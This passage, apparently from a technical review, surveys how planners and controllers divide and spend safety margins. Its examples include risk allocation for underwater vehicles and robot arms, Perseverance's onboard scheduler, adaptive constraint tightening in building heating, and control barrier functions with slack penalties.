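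The algorithm may still miss the best allocation. It divides free allowance equally without checking where it would lower the cost most, and it stops as soon as every step is at its required clearance. Suppose a two-step mission has a 5% limit and a standard deviation of 10 metres, and each metre of height costs 3 units at the first step and 1 at the second. A uniform split gives each step 2.5% and a height of 19.6 metres, for a total cost of 78.4. Both steps are then at their required clearance, so the algorithm stops, although shares of 3.75% and 1.25% would have cut the cost to 75.8. At the best split, a little more allowance would lower the cost by the same amount at either step. Both steps would then have the same shadow price, and moving allowance between them would gain nothing.

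Obstacles can also keep the algorithm from finding the best path. If the first path goes to the left of a rock, the algorithm moves risk allowance to the steps that pass the rock. A path to the right might be better with a different allocation, but the algorithm may never try it. Ono and Williams therefore claim steady improvement but do not guarantee a global optimum.

Ono and colleagues address both difficulties in a later system, the p-Sulu planner. When there are no obstacles and the timetable is fixed, it chooses the path and the allocation together by solving a convex optimisation problem, for which standard solvers can find the global optimum. With obstacles, the planner considers the different ways around them and discards any group of routes that can't beat the best plan found so far. It chooses the timetable with another search of the same kind. The result is only near-optimal for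 the original limit, because the planner still relies on the union bound.

The p-Sulu planner also accepts several risk limits at once. In one example, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The chance of missing one of these goals must be below 1%, while the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must be below 0.0001%. The planner allocates risk separately under each limit, so it can't use the larger allowance to fly closer to the storm. It also reserves some risk for course corrections that exceed what the controls can deliver, because the clearance formula doesn't hold in those cases.

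### The underwater-vehicle test

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm in a simulation of an underwater vehicle mapping the floor of Monterey Bay, California. They based the simulated vehicle's dynamics on those of a real vehicle operated by the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute and used measured seabed depths. The plan covered 100 seconds in 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. They aimed to keep the average planned altitude as low as possible, because a vehicle close to the seabed can map it in more detail.

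Ono and Williams compared the algorithm with two earlier methods. Ellipsoidal relaxation also divides the limit among the steps, but uniformly and with a much more cautious formula. Particle Control simulates a set of possible disturbances, 20 in this test, and looks for a plan that keeps enough of the simulated vehicles safe. They then checked each method's plan in 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Failure rate | Average altitude | Computing time |
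|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Particle Control | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481 s |

Iterative Risk Allocation reduced the average altitude by 44% compared with ellipsoidal relaxation while staying within the limit. It assigned much of the allowance to a few critical steps, such as those at the top of an underwater mountain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from this uneven allocation, because the two methods also use different formulas. Including a uniform split under the union bound in the comparison would have separated the two effects.

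Particle Control's plan flew slightly lower but exceeded the risk limit. The method estimates risk very coarsely, since with 20 simulated vehicles a 5% limit allows just one to crash. Computing the plan also took almost five times as long as flying it would. Ono and Williams infer that the best altitude within the limit lies between 51.1 and 55.2 metres, which would put their own plan within 10% of the best. That is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a plan that exceeds the limit isn't necessarily better than every plan that respects it.

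Achieving the lower altitude raised the failure rate at least 3,700-fold. A 5% risk allowance per 100 seconds is also far too high for a real survey, because the real vehicle's missions last up to 20 hours, which is 720 times as long. At a 3.7% risk per 100 seconds, the vehicle would have practically no chance of surviving a 20-hour mission. A 5% limit on that whole mission would allow an average risk of about 0.007% per 100 seconds.

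### When adding up the risks overstates the total

Iterative Risk Allocation left 1.3 percentage points of the 5% unused in the test. Part of the reason may be the union bound, which ignores the possibility that one run fails at several steps. Ono and colleagues work out how much this matters. For five steps with a 1% risk each, the sum is always 5%, but the true mission risk depends on how the failures are related:

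| Relation between failures | True mission risk | Allowance wasted |
|---|---|---|
| No run fails at more than one step | 5% | none |
| Failures are independent | 4.9% | 0.1 points |
| A run that fails at one step fails at all five | 1% | 4 points |

When N steps always fail together, the bound wastes (N − 1)/N of the allowance. When failures are independent, the waste is roughly proportional to the square of the limit, so it is negligible for small limits. For example, with a 1% limit divided among many steps, the true risk is still about 0.995%. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the low-waste case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another.

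That argument is weaker for consecutive steps past the same hazard. A vehicle that is too deep now will probably still be too deep five seconds later. If the failures in the Monterey Bay test had been independent and the algorithm had used the full allowance, the failure rate would have been about 4.9%. The measured rate was 3.7%, probably because failures overlapped or the algorithm stopped while some of the allowance was still assigned to steps that didn't need it. Ono and Williams don't separate these causes.

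The bound also depends on how finely the planner divides time. If the 20 steps in the ridge example become 40, each uniform share falls to 0.125% and the clearance rises from 28.1 to 30.2 metres, even though the physical danger has hardly changed. With fewer steps, however, the vehicle may hit something between them.

Some constraints need no share of the risk allowance. A robot avoids a rectangular obstacle if it stays beyond any one of the four sides, but a uniform split divides the obstacle's share equally among all four. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, prove that the planner can give the obstacle's whole share to the side the robot relies on. This makes that side's share four times as large and requires no extra optimisation.

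### How much performance the extra risk buys

Later work on spacecraft gives a cleaner comparison than the underwater test because it changes only the allocation. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, simulated a spacecraft docking with another in orbit. Covariance steering plans the average path and how strongly the controller corrects deviations from it, which determines how widely the possible paths spread. The approaching craft could have at most a 3% chance of leaving a line-of-sight region over 15 steps.

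A uniform split produced a true risk of 1.23%, less than half the limit. With Iterative Risk Allocation, the reported risk was 2.998%, which is surprisingly close to the limit. Independent failures spread over many steps would give about 2.96%, and overlapping failures would give less. Nearly all the risk may therefore have been on one constraint, or the reported figure may be closer to the sum of the step risks than to the true total. In either case, the calculated risk more than doubled.

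Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report that the new plan only slightly reduced the objective, which combines control effort with distance from the target. The plan also allowed a wider, though still permitted, spread of final positions and speeds. Going by the reported figures, this slight improvement would come with about 18 more violations per thousand dockings. As in the ten-step mission, an exact optimiser makes such a trade for any gain at all.

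Equal total allowances can lead to very different levels of risk, as an example from *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) shows. The paper uses conformal prediction, which sets safety margins from past forecasting errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. A simple model forecasts a system's output four steps ahead. Calafiore measures its errors in 120 trial runs and ranks them by size at each step. The margin for each step is one of the largest errors, and a step with a bigger share of the risk gets a smaller margin. For example, the margin might be the largest error at one step and the fourth largest at another.

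The controller picks the largest constant input that keeps the forecast plus its margin below an output limit at all four steps. Calafiore divided the same total allowance of 22% in three ways and averaged the results over 1,000 sets of trial runs:

| Shares for steps 1 to 4 | Mean input | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| 5.5% each | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

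The output rises over the four steps and comes closest to its limit in the last ones, so giving those steps more of the risk allowance permits a larger input. Compared with the most cautious split, the boldest one raised the input by 47% and the violation rate sevenfold. Compared with the uniform split, it raised the input by only 5% and the violation rate by 41%. These splits all add up to the same 22%, so the total alone does not distinguish the controllers.

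All three violation rates are far below 22%, mostly because of how the method calculates that figure. On average, a new error exceeds the largest of 120 past errors with probability 1/121, the second largest with probability 2/121, and so on. In all three allocations, these probabilities add up to 10/121, or 8.3%. The 22% is higher because it must hold with at least about 91% confidence for the particular 120 runs that the designer collected. In the simulations, the output left the forecast range in about 6% of runs, which is less than 8.3% because some runs left it at more than one step. The controller's violation rate was even lower because only upward errors can break its limit and the output was far below that limit in the early steps.

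Most of the unused allowance in this example is therefore protection against an unlucky sample, and more trial runs would reduce the need for it. A better way of combining the steps would help less. Calafiore shows that if the errors at different steps were independent, the uniform margins would justify a total of 20.3% instead of 22%.

### Allocating risk while searching for a path

Iterative Risk Allocation improves a complete plan, but some planners build a path piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) picks random points on a map and grows branches towards them until one reaches the goal. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) adds risk allocation to a planner of this type. It converts distance into risk with the Cantelli bound that Canary uses. The bound has to hold for any distribution with the given mean and variance,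 so a small share of the risk requires a very large clearance. The paper's test had a 10% risk limit, 1,000 steps and 10 obstacles, so a uniform split gave each obstacle 0.001% at each step. Under this bound, that share requires a clearance of 316 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution.

Ekenberg and colleagues reverse the usual order. Their planner first draws a branch, then calculates the smallest share of risk each step needs at its actual distance from the obstacles, and finally checks whether the total fits the branch's allowance. Each ten-step branch may use 0.1%. If it uses only 0.02%, the planner passes the remaining 0.08% to the branches that grow from its end, so the next one may use 0.18%. The planner does all this before the robot moves. Updating the allowance during execution requires separate methods.

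With the same random points and 10% limit, the average tree grew from 3,101 nodes under the uniform split to 8,175 with better allocation. When Ekenberg and colleagues reduced the limit to 2%, the tree still had 3,348 nodes. An operator could therefore make the limit five times stricter and still explore slightly more of the map than under the uniform split. The comparison counts nodes but doesn't measure path length or actual collisions. Ekenberg and colleagues add that some conservatism remains because of the union bound.

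In a cluttered space, there may be no path that satisfies the uniform split, so Iterative Risk Allocation has no valid plan to start from. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) met this problem with robot arms in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*. Their planner, p-Chekov, moves unused allowance to points on the path that exceed their share. It also pushes the path away from obstacles at those points, and it repeats both steps until the plan passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

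In simulation, p-Chekov planned motions for a seven-jointed arm on 500 tasks in each of two tabletop scenes, with a 10% limit on collisions. The arm carried out each plan 100 times. In the scene with a pole, it collided in 11.4% of all runs, compared with 27.5% for a planner that ignored uncertainty. In the scene with a container, the rates were 16.5% and 41.0%.

Plans with a collision rate close to the 10% allowance must have been rare, even though the average rate was 11.4%. Dai and colleagues counted a plan as acceptable if it had no more than 15 collisions in 100 runs, to allow for chance. In the two scenes, 88% and 82% of the plans passed. The plans that passed collided in only about 0.1% of runs, compared with about 88% for those that failed. The successful plans therefore left most of their allowance unused, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to poor risk allocation. In 4.6%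 of the container tasks, the plan failed because of collisions that occurred between the points the planner had checked.

### Using an allowance that rests on estimates

Every conversion from risk to distance requires a mean and a standard deviation, which in practice the designer has to estimate. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour show that when a planner treats an estimated mean as exact and uses its whole allowance, the true risk exceeds the limit half the time. This is because the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and one of these errors puts the vehicle too close to the hazard. Collecting more data makes the excess smaller but not less frequent.

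Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour add clearance for possible error in the estimates, at a confidence level the designer chooses. In a simulation, a robot had to pass two walls whose positions were uncertain, with at most a 5% chance of a collision over ten steps. The planner estimated the walls' positions from 1,259 samples, and they repeated the experiment 100 times with new samples. The violation rate was typically between 1% and 2%. A planner that knew the exact distributions had a violation rate of about 4.8% and finished slightly closer to its target.

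The difference of about three percentage points protects against uncertainty about the walls, although it looks like the unused margin that risk allocation is meant to recover. Moving it to other steps would remove that protection. More data can safely free this margin, because the two planners' costs converge as the number of samples grows.

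## Carrying unspent margin forward during a mission

A risk allocation is only a forecast. Once a mission is under way, some activities finish early, some steps turn out safer than expected, and the agent has allowance left over. The remaining budget is the part of a total safety allowance that the agent has not yet used during a run. How to calculate it depends on what the limit measures:

| Limit for the whole mission | What has happened so far | Remaining budget |
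|---|---|---|
| 100 units of energy | The agent has used 30 units instead of the planned 50 | 70 units |
| 5% chance of failure | The agent has survived a step with a 1% risk | 4.04% |
| Violations in at most 1% of 1,000 hours | No violations in 900 hours | 10 violations in the last 100 hours |

Unused time, energy and accumulated-cost budgets carry over by subtraction, so an agent that saves 20 units early can use them later. The risk taken on a dangerous step, however, still counts against the risk budget after the agent survives it. If a limit applies to an average over time, quiet periods allow more violations later, and these may come close together. A planner can use the updated margin to revise its plan, and a learned policy can take it as an input.

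### Updating a probability limit

Suppose a mission may fail with probability at most D, and the agent takes a step with risk r. Let d be the limit on the risk of everything after that step. The mission can fail at the step itself, or the agent can survive it, with probability 1 − r, and fail later. The total stays within the limit if

r + (1 − r)d ≤ D, so d ≤ (D − r)/(1 − r)

With D = 5% and r = 1%, the new limit is 4/99, or 4.04%. Four more steps at 1% reduce it to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%, which is too little for a sixth step. Subtracting a full percentage point each time, as the union bound does, would be slightly stricter.

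An agent with a 5% limit on its probability of failure can exceed that limit over the whole mission if it resets its allowance partway through because it is still unharmed. Resetting to 5% at the halfway point allows a total failure probability of up to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the agent resets before each of ten steps and uses the whole allowance every time, the total is 40%.

Energy carries over in full because an agent can make up for heavy use early in a run by using less later, but it can't make up for a failure. If the designer counts failure as a cost of 1 and gives the mission a budget of 0.05, an agent that survives a step has used none of the budget, so simple subtraction would leave it the full 0.05. An agent that fails has used 20 times the budget, and no later saving can offset that. The formula corrects for this by reducing the remaining budget of surviving runs to account for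 the ones that fail.

An agent can carry forward risk that it planned for but never took. If an underwater vehicle measures the current just before a step and finds that the risk is 0.2% instead of the planned 1%, its remaining limit is 4.81%. The estimate has to come before the outcome, because every step the vehicle survived looks free of risk in hindsight, and updating on that basis amounts to resetting the limit.

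The agent may also end a step in better or worse conditions than average. Suppose a plan has a total risk of 5%, with 1% at the first step. Half of the surviving vehicles then reach calm water, where the rest of the plan has a 1% risk, and half reach rough water, where it has a 7.1% risk. The average is 4.04%, as the formula requires. Now suppose the vehicles in calm water revise their plans to use the full 4.04%, while those in rough water keep the original plan because they can't reduce their risk. The total rises to 6.5% because the low risk in calm water no longer offsets the high risk in rough water.

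*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) gives a rule that prevents this. From the agent's current state, the new plan's probability of finishing safely must be at least γ times the old plan's. With γ = 1, replanning can never increase the risk, and the controller always has a valid option because it can keep the old plan. With γ slightly below 1, each replan can give up a little safety, and the factors multiply. For example, a controller that needs a 95% chance of success but starts with a 99% plan can replan ten times with γ = 0.996, since 0.99 × 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.951. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) likewise updates its probability constraints using the controller's observations while preserving the original limit.

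A planner can also prepare for these different situations before the mission starts. Exact planning is slow because all the situations share one limit. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) checks each possible history separately, against a condition strict enough to keep the total risk within the limit. On problems small enough to solve exactly, it earned a few percent less reward on average but ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state. It also permits more risk when the expected reward is higher, so a vehicle may pass close to an obstacle for a valuable sample but not for an ordinary one.

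Ayton and Williams assume that the agent can tell whether it has failed. A robot with hidden damage can't tell, so its planner must account for the chance that it has already failed. *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derives the risk calculation for agents that only partly observe their situation.

### Spending saved time and energy on Mars

Operators on Earth have few opportunities to contact a Mars rover, so they plan one or more Martian days, called sols, at a time. For NASA's Curiosity rover, they gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration, because an activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators chose durations long enough to keep such cancellations below one in 100 plans.

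This protection left much of the rover's time and energy unused. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of Curiosity's campaigns in which activities under-ran by 28% on average. Gaines and colleagues give the same study's figure as "more than 20%". When the rover finished an activity early, it stayed awake until the next start time, using energy while idle.

The Perseverance rover has used a more flexible system, the Onboard Planner, since October 2023. Operators send a list of activities with priorities, permitted time windows and dependencies, such as "take pictures only after the drive". The planner places the activities in order of priority, each in a slot that satisfies the constraints. It never moves an activity it has already placed, so it may miss the best schedule, but it needs little computing power. This matters because it shares a 133 MHz processor with the rest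 of the rover's software.

A second program handles small deviations. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if a motor is still too cold. The planner builds a new schedule when the rover wakes up, at regular intervals, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. In an example from *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024), the motors warm up faster than predicted, so the drive starts and ends early. The required science follows at once, and the rover then has time and energy for an optional observation.

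When the rover is ahead of schedule, the planner uses the measured savings but keeps the same resource limits. It still keeps the battery's charge within its limits, caps peak power, reserves time for communication, heats the motors before use and saves enough charge for the start of the next plan. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, says that drives can't take the battery below 40%. The engineers did, however, drop a planned check on data volume because it would have gained too little.

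Flexible timing removes some incidental protection, because in a fixed schedule the padding after one activity also protects the next. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, warns that once the planner reduces this padding, an activity that runs long can push a drive past its latest permitted start. Operators can prevent this by setting cut-off times for the activities before the drive.

The team introduced the system in stages. Parjan and Gaines report that tests of the first release covered 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies, which engineers resolved with software fixes or new operating rules. The first trial on Mars gave the planner control for about 30 minutes with dummy activities. The next trial added communication, heating and sleep, and the last covered a full sol of real work. The team also rehearsed operations with a nearly identical rover on Earth.

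The first operational version could shift and shorten activities but kept them in order, so the rover used the time it saved to sleep and conserve energy for later sols. The next version could reorder activities, extend drives and add optional activities if there was enough time and energy.

By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols and had rescheduled 10,688 times, about 16 times per sol. Moffi and colleagues credit it with nearly 800 metres of extra driving by late 2024, including up to 75 metres in one drive. When sample collection failed on sols 942 and 947, the planner shut the rover down and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The team could try again on the next sol instead of using that sol to recharge.

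Chien also reports that 96% of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 sols, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. He describes this analysis as informal, and nobody can rerun the same sols with a fixed schedule for comparison. The mission filed 159 incident reports between the new system's introduction and early 2025, and 25 of them were related to the system. None of those 25 led the team to stop using it.

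Saved energy carries over only if the battery has room for it. In the first months, the rover had to discard about 20% of its savings because of limits on the battery's charge. Optional activities avoid this by using the energy on the same sol. Waldram notes that operators still find it hard to use all the savings, because their cautious model predicts a lower charge than the rover has.

### Preparing optional branches in advance

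Perseverance's planner decides during the sol whether an optional activity fits. Operators who want to inspect every possibility beforehand can use a branched plan, which combines a safe main plan with optional branches. The agent takes a branch only if it meets that branch's condition, such as a minimum battery charge, when it reaches the branch.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has 100 units of energy and must not run out in more than 5% of missions. The outward journey uses 40 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the return uses 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The two amounts are independent and normally distributed. An optional survey at the far end uses exactly 15 units.

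| Plan | Missions with the survey | Missions that run out of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Never survey | 0% | 3.7% |
| Always survey | 100% | 33% |
| Survey only with at least 63.2 units left | 37% | 4.0% |

A fixed plan has to leave the survey out, but the branched plan can include it because 63.2 units are enough for the survey and the return with 95% confidence. More than a third of missions gain a survey, and the overall failure rate rises by only about 0.4 percentage points.

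The designer still has to check the total risk of running out of energy across all branches. Missions with the survey run out about 1% of the time, while those without it, which used more energy on the outward journey, run out 5.9% of the time. A test applied only to the survey branch would leave out the missions that were already low on energy.

Each extra branch also needs testing. Perseverance's software includes a limited form of branching, called switch groups, that chooses among a few versions of an activity with different resource needs. Waldram lists switch groups among the features the mission decided not to enable because their benefit did not justify the effort.

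### Limits on the average over time

For some harms, the total matters more than the timing. In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) note that high stress wears out a wind turbine's blades if it occurs too often, and that an office can occasionally be too cold without much harm. They therefore limit the average share of time steps with a violation. Earlier controllers of the same type applied the limit to each step separately and had far fewer violations than the limit allowed.

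A limit on the average violation rate doesn't control when the violations occur. Under a 1% limit over 1,000 hours, a controller that has gone 900 hours without a violation may break the constraint in ten of the last 100. That is a rate of 10% over those 100 hours, and the ten hours may be consecutive. A designer can prevent this by capping the number of unused violations the controller carries forward or by limiting violations in any one day.

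Choosing when to spend margin is sometimes useful. *Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC* (Ghosh, Cortes-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for a battery in a small electricity network with solar panels. The controller should normally keep the battery's charge within a set range. An extra fee applies to the network's highest demand between 4 pm and 9 pm, so the controller favours those hours when it lets the charge leave the range. A further step prevents excessive charging and discharging, which could damage the battery.

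### Adjusting a constraint after each violation

A predictive controller plans ahead, carries out the first action and plans again with new measurements. Because its forecasts contain errors, designers often tighten the constraint. A heating controller that must keep a room above 21°C might plan for at least 21.5°C. If the extra half-degree is more than the forecast errors require, the building wastes energy. An adaptive controller adjusts the margin during operation, tightening the constraint after frequent violations and relaxing it when violations are rare.

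Ghosh and colleagues base the correction on the average violation rate so far, and prove that this rate converges to the limit, but only for an idealised controller. Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023), in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, point out that updates based on averages may converge slowly. They instead use past data to estimate how the tightening affects the probability of a violation. Ghosh and colleagues reply that this needs a lot of data and may cause significant violations if the pattern of disturbances changes.

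Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2026), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, object to the idealised controller for a practical reason. It must be able to prevent a violation at the very next step whenever the average is too high, but a cold building takes time to warm up. Their own method keeps a running balance, which it updates every 15 minutes:

α_t = α_{t−1} + η(α − v_t)

Here α is the permitted violation rate, v_t is 1 if the temperature is outside the comfort range and 0 if it isn't, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, each comfortable quarter-hour adds 0.005 to the balance and each violation removes 0.095, so 19 comfortable quarter-hours offset one violation.

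The balance determines how much the controller tightens the constraint. With a balance of 0.1, the controller tightens it enough to cover 90% of the forecast errors in its past data. With a balance of 1 or above, it doesn't tighten the constraint at all. If the balance falls to zero or below, the building's ordinary controller takes over until the balance is positive again. The ordinary controller also takes over if the temperature leaves a wider operating range.

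Adding up the updates shows why the method keeps to its limit in the long run. After t steps,

average violation rate = α + (α₀ − α_t)/(ηt)

where α₀ is the starting balance. As long as the balance never falls below some fixed floor, any excess over α shrinks towards zero as t grows. The ordinary controller provides the floor, because it keeps the violation rate at or below α if it runs for long enough. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the forecasts.

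However, the guarantee doesn't cover any particular week. With η = 0.1, a starting balance of 1 allows about ten extra violations. When Shi and colleagues started a one-week trial with this balance, the average violation rate was above the 5% target before it settled.

A long comfortable period has a similar effect, because the balance has no upper limit. At a 5% target, a week without violations raises the balance from zero to about 3.4. The controller would then start tightening the constraint only after about 25 violations in a row, or more than six hours, and the ordinary controller would take over only after about nine hours. In one two-week trial in mild weather, violations stayed below the target and the controller ended up with no tightening.

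### Comfort and energy in four buildings

Shi and colleagues tested the method in one real building and three simulated ones: a house in Brussels, a school in Copenhagen and an office floor in Chicago. The simulations covered two weeks around the coldest part of the year, when heating demand was highest. Rooms had to be at least 21°C when occupied and 18°C otherwise. The table shows the energy each setting saved compared with the building's ordinary controller, with the measured violation rate in brackets.

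| Building | 1.25% limit | 5% limit | No tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 29.0% saved (1.1%) | 30.1% saved (4.5%) | 32.1% saved (19.9%) |
| School | 8.9% saved (1.1%) | 11.2% saved (4.2%) | 14.4% saved (20.8%) |
| Office floor | 23.0% saved (1.2%) | 27.1% saved (4.8%) | 29.7% saved (18.0%) |

The average violation rate was within the limit in every building, and usually close to it. Most of the savings were achieved even with the 1.25% limit, so they came mainly from better control rather than extra discomfort. The house's ordinary controller, for example, kept the temperature at 20.5°C during unoccupied periods, although 18°C was enough. Raising the limit from 1.25% to 5% roughly quadrupled the violations and saved only another 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. Removing the tightening raised violations to about 20% and saved a further 1.9 to 3.2 points.

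The real building was the Polydome, a 600-square-metre lecture hall in Lausanne, where the researchers ran the method during the spring and summer of 2024. They compared several days under each setting with similar weather:

| Controller | Energy per hour | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 2.10 kWh | 0% |
| Adaptive, 5% limit | 1.67 kWh | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, 10% limit | 1.59 kWh | 8.3% |

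The 5% limit saved 20.5% of the energy, and the 10% limit saved 24.3%. Much of the saving probably came from reducing unnecessary cooling, since the ordinary controller aimed for 23°C even though the comfort range extended to 25°C. The comparison used only four to six days per setting and matched them by weather, so differences in how many people used the hall could also have affected the result.

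The method counts violations but ignores their size. Under the 5% limit, the simulated house and school had similar violation rates, but discomfort was 0.03 kelvin-hours in the house and 0.88 in the school. This measure is the number of degrees outside the range multiplied by the time spent there. Shi and colleagues suggest changing v_t to reflect the size of each violation, so that a room five degrees too cold would use up more of the balance than one a tenth of a degree too cold.

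## How fast a controller may approach a safety boundary

A vehicle can't undo a collision the way a heating system can rewarm a cold room. For moving machines, the safety margin is often the physical distance from an unsafe state. A robot that kept a large fixed distance from every obstacle could not pass through a doorway or reach into a cupboard, so control engineers often limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle instead. The robot can then move quickly in open space but must slow down near the boundary.

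The usual tool is a control barrier function, h, a measure that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near a wall, h can be the clearance in metres. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant that the designer sets. Unlike a limit on the failure probability of a whole mission, this condition applies at every moment. To see what it guarantees, multiply h by e^(κt) and differentiate:

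d/dt [h e^(κt)] = e^(κt) (dh/dt + κh) ≥ 0

The product never falls below its starting value, h(0), so

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−κt)

With 10 metres of clearance and κ = 1 per second, at least 3.7 metres remain after one second and 1.4 metres after two. The clearance can shrink towards zero but never reaches it. This guarantee depends on every state having at least one available action that satisfies the condition, as the formal definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) requires.

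### What a larger κ gains and costs

A larger κ lets the robot approach faster, as the table shows for a vehicle 10 metres from a wall. The last column assumes the vehicle moves at its fastest permitted speed, reacts after 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking for a car.

| κ (per second) | Fastest approach | Least clearance after 1 s | Shortest time to come within 1 m | Distance needed to react and stop |
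|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 4.6 s | 2.6 m |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 3.7 m | 2.3 s | 8.3 m |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.2 s | 29 m |

Doubling κ halves the travel time but leaves less margin for delay and error. At κ = 2, the vehicle hits the wall because its brakes can't slow it as quickly as the condition requires. Clearance alone is then not a valid barrier function, and the designer has to include speed in h. At κ = 1, the vehicle stops in time only if the braking figure is right. If the brakes are half as strong as the model assumes, the vehicle needs 14.5 metres to stop, which is too far to stop in time. With the same weak brakes at κ = 0.5, it needs 4.1 metres and still stops safely.

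A small κ is not safer against every kind of error. If a steady water current carries a robot towards the boundary at 0.5 metres per second and the model omits the current, the robot can end up 0.5/κ metres past the boundary. That is one metre at κ = 0.5 but 25 centimetres at κ = 2, provided the robot can respond at once. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set.

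Designers can also account for delay in h itself. In *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments*, Safari and Hoagg (2024) construct barrier functions from laser scans that arrive at regular intervals. They exclude a disc around each detected point, large enough to contain the obstacle until newer scans replace the old one. In their simplest version, the radius is twice the obstacle's top speed multiplied by the time between scans. For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second and a scan every 0.2 seconds, that is 0.6 metres. Faster obstacles and less frequent scans require larger discs, which may leave no safe region.

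### Changing the desired action as little as possible

A barrier function usually works as a filter on another controller, which pursues the task and may ignore safety. At each step, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh

where u_des is the action the task controller proposes and u is the action the robot takes. For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

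Suppose a robot's task controller asks for 8 metres per second towards a wall and κ = 1. At 10 metres from the wall, the filter changes nothing. Below 8 metres it starts to slow the robot, and at 5 metres it allows at most 5 metres per second. If the robot is moving at an angle, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity directed towards the wall.

The program always has a solution if the robot can stop instantly and the obstacles are still, because standing still doesn't reduce h. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) relies on this. Real machines often don't have this option. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which concerns uncrewed boats, the program can have no solution because the boats start too close together or wind and currents push them closer.

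Conditions can also conflict. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes a humanoid robot with its wrist between two shelves. If the wrist is too close to both, one condition requires it to move up and the other down. No action satisfies both conditions, even though the robot could safely slide its arm straight out.

### Paying to break the condition

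In such cases, the filter can use a slack variable s to relax the condition, at a penalty, to

dh/dt ≥ −κh − s, with s ≥ 0

The variable s lets the robot near the wall approach it s metres per second faster than the original condition allows. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that an action found this way may not be safe.

The result depends on the penalty's form and weight. For the robot with a desired speed of 8 metres per second and κ = 1, a quadratic penalty adds the weight times s² to the quantity the filter minimises, and a linear penalty adds the weight times s.

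| Penalty | Speed 2 m from the wall | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| No slack allowed | 2.0 m/s | 0 |
| Quadratic, price 1 | 5.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| Quadratic, price 9 | 2.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Quadratic, price 99 | 2.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Linear, price 12 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Linear, price 16 | 2.0 m/s | 0 |

With a quadratic penalty, the robot always breaks the condition a little, because the penalty is almost zero for small amounts of slack. It can therefore hit the wall even when it could have stopped.

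A linear penalty prevents this if its weight is high enough. The penalty is then exact, meaning that the filter uses slack only when no action satisfies the original conditions. *ElastiQP* (2026), which describes a solver built on this principle, states that the weight must exceed the constraint's multiplier (shadow price). In the example, the multiplier is 12 at two metres from the wall and rises to 16 at the wall. Schoellig and colleagues note that designers often combine linear and quadratic penalties, since the linear term keeps the penalty exact and the quadratic term discourages large violations.

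A linear penalty weight that is large enough for ordinary commands may be too small for an unusual one, because the weight must at least equal the shadow price, which depends on the desired action. If the task controller commands 20 metres per second instead of 8, the robot with a weight of 16 hits the wall at 12 metres per second. The weight would have to be at least 40 to stop it.

### Finding the smallest necessary relaxation first

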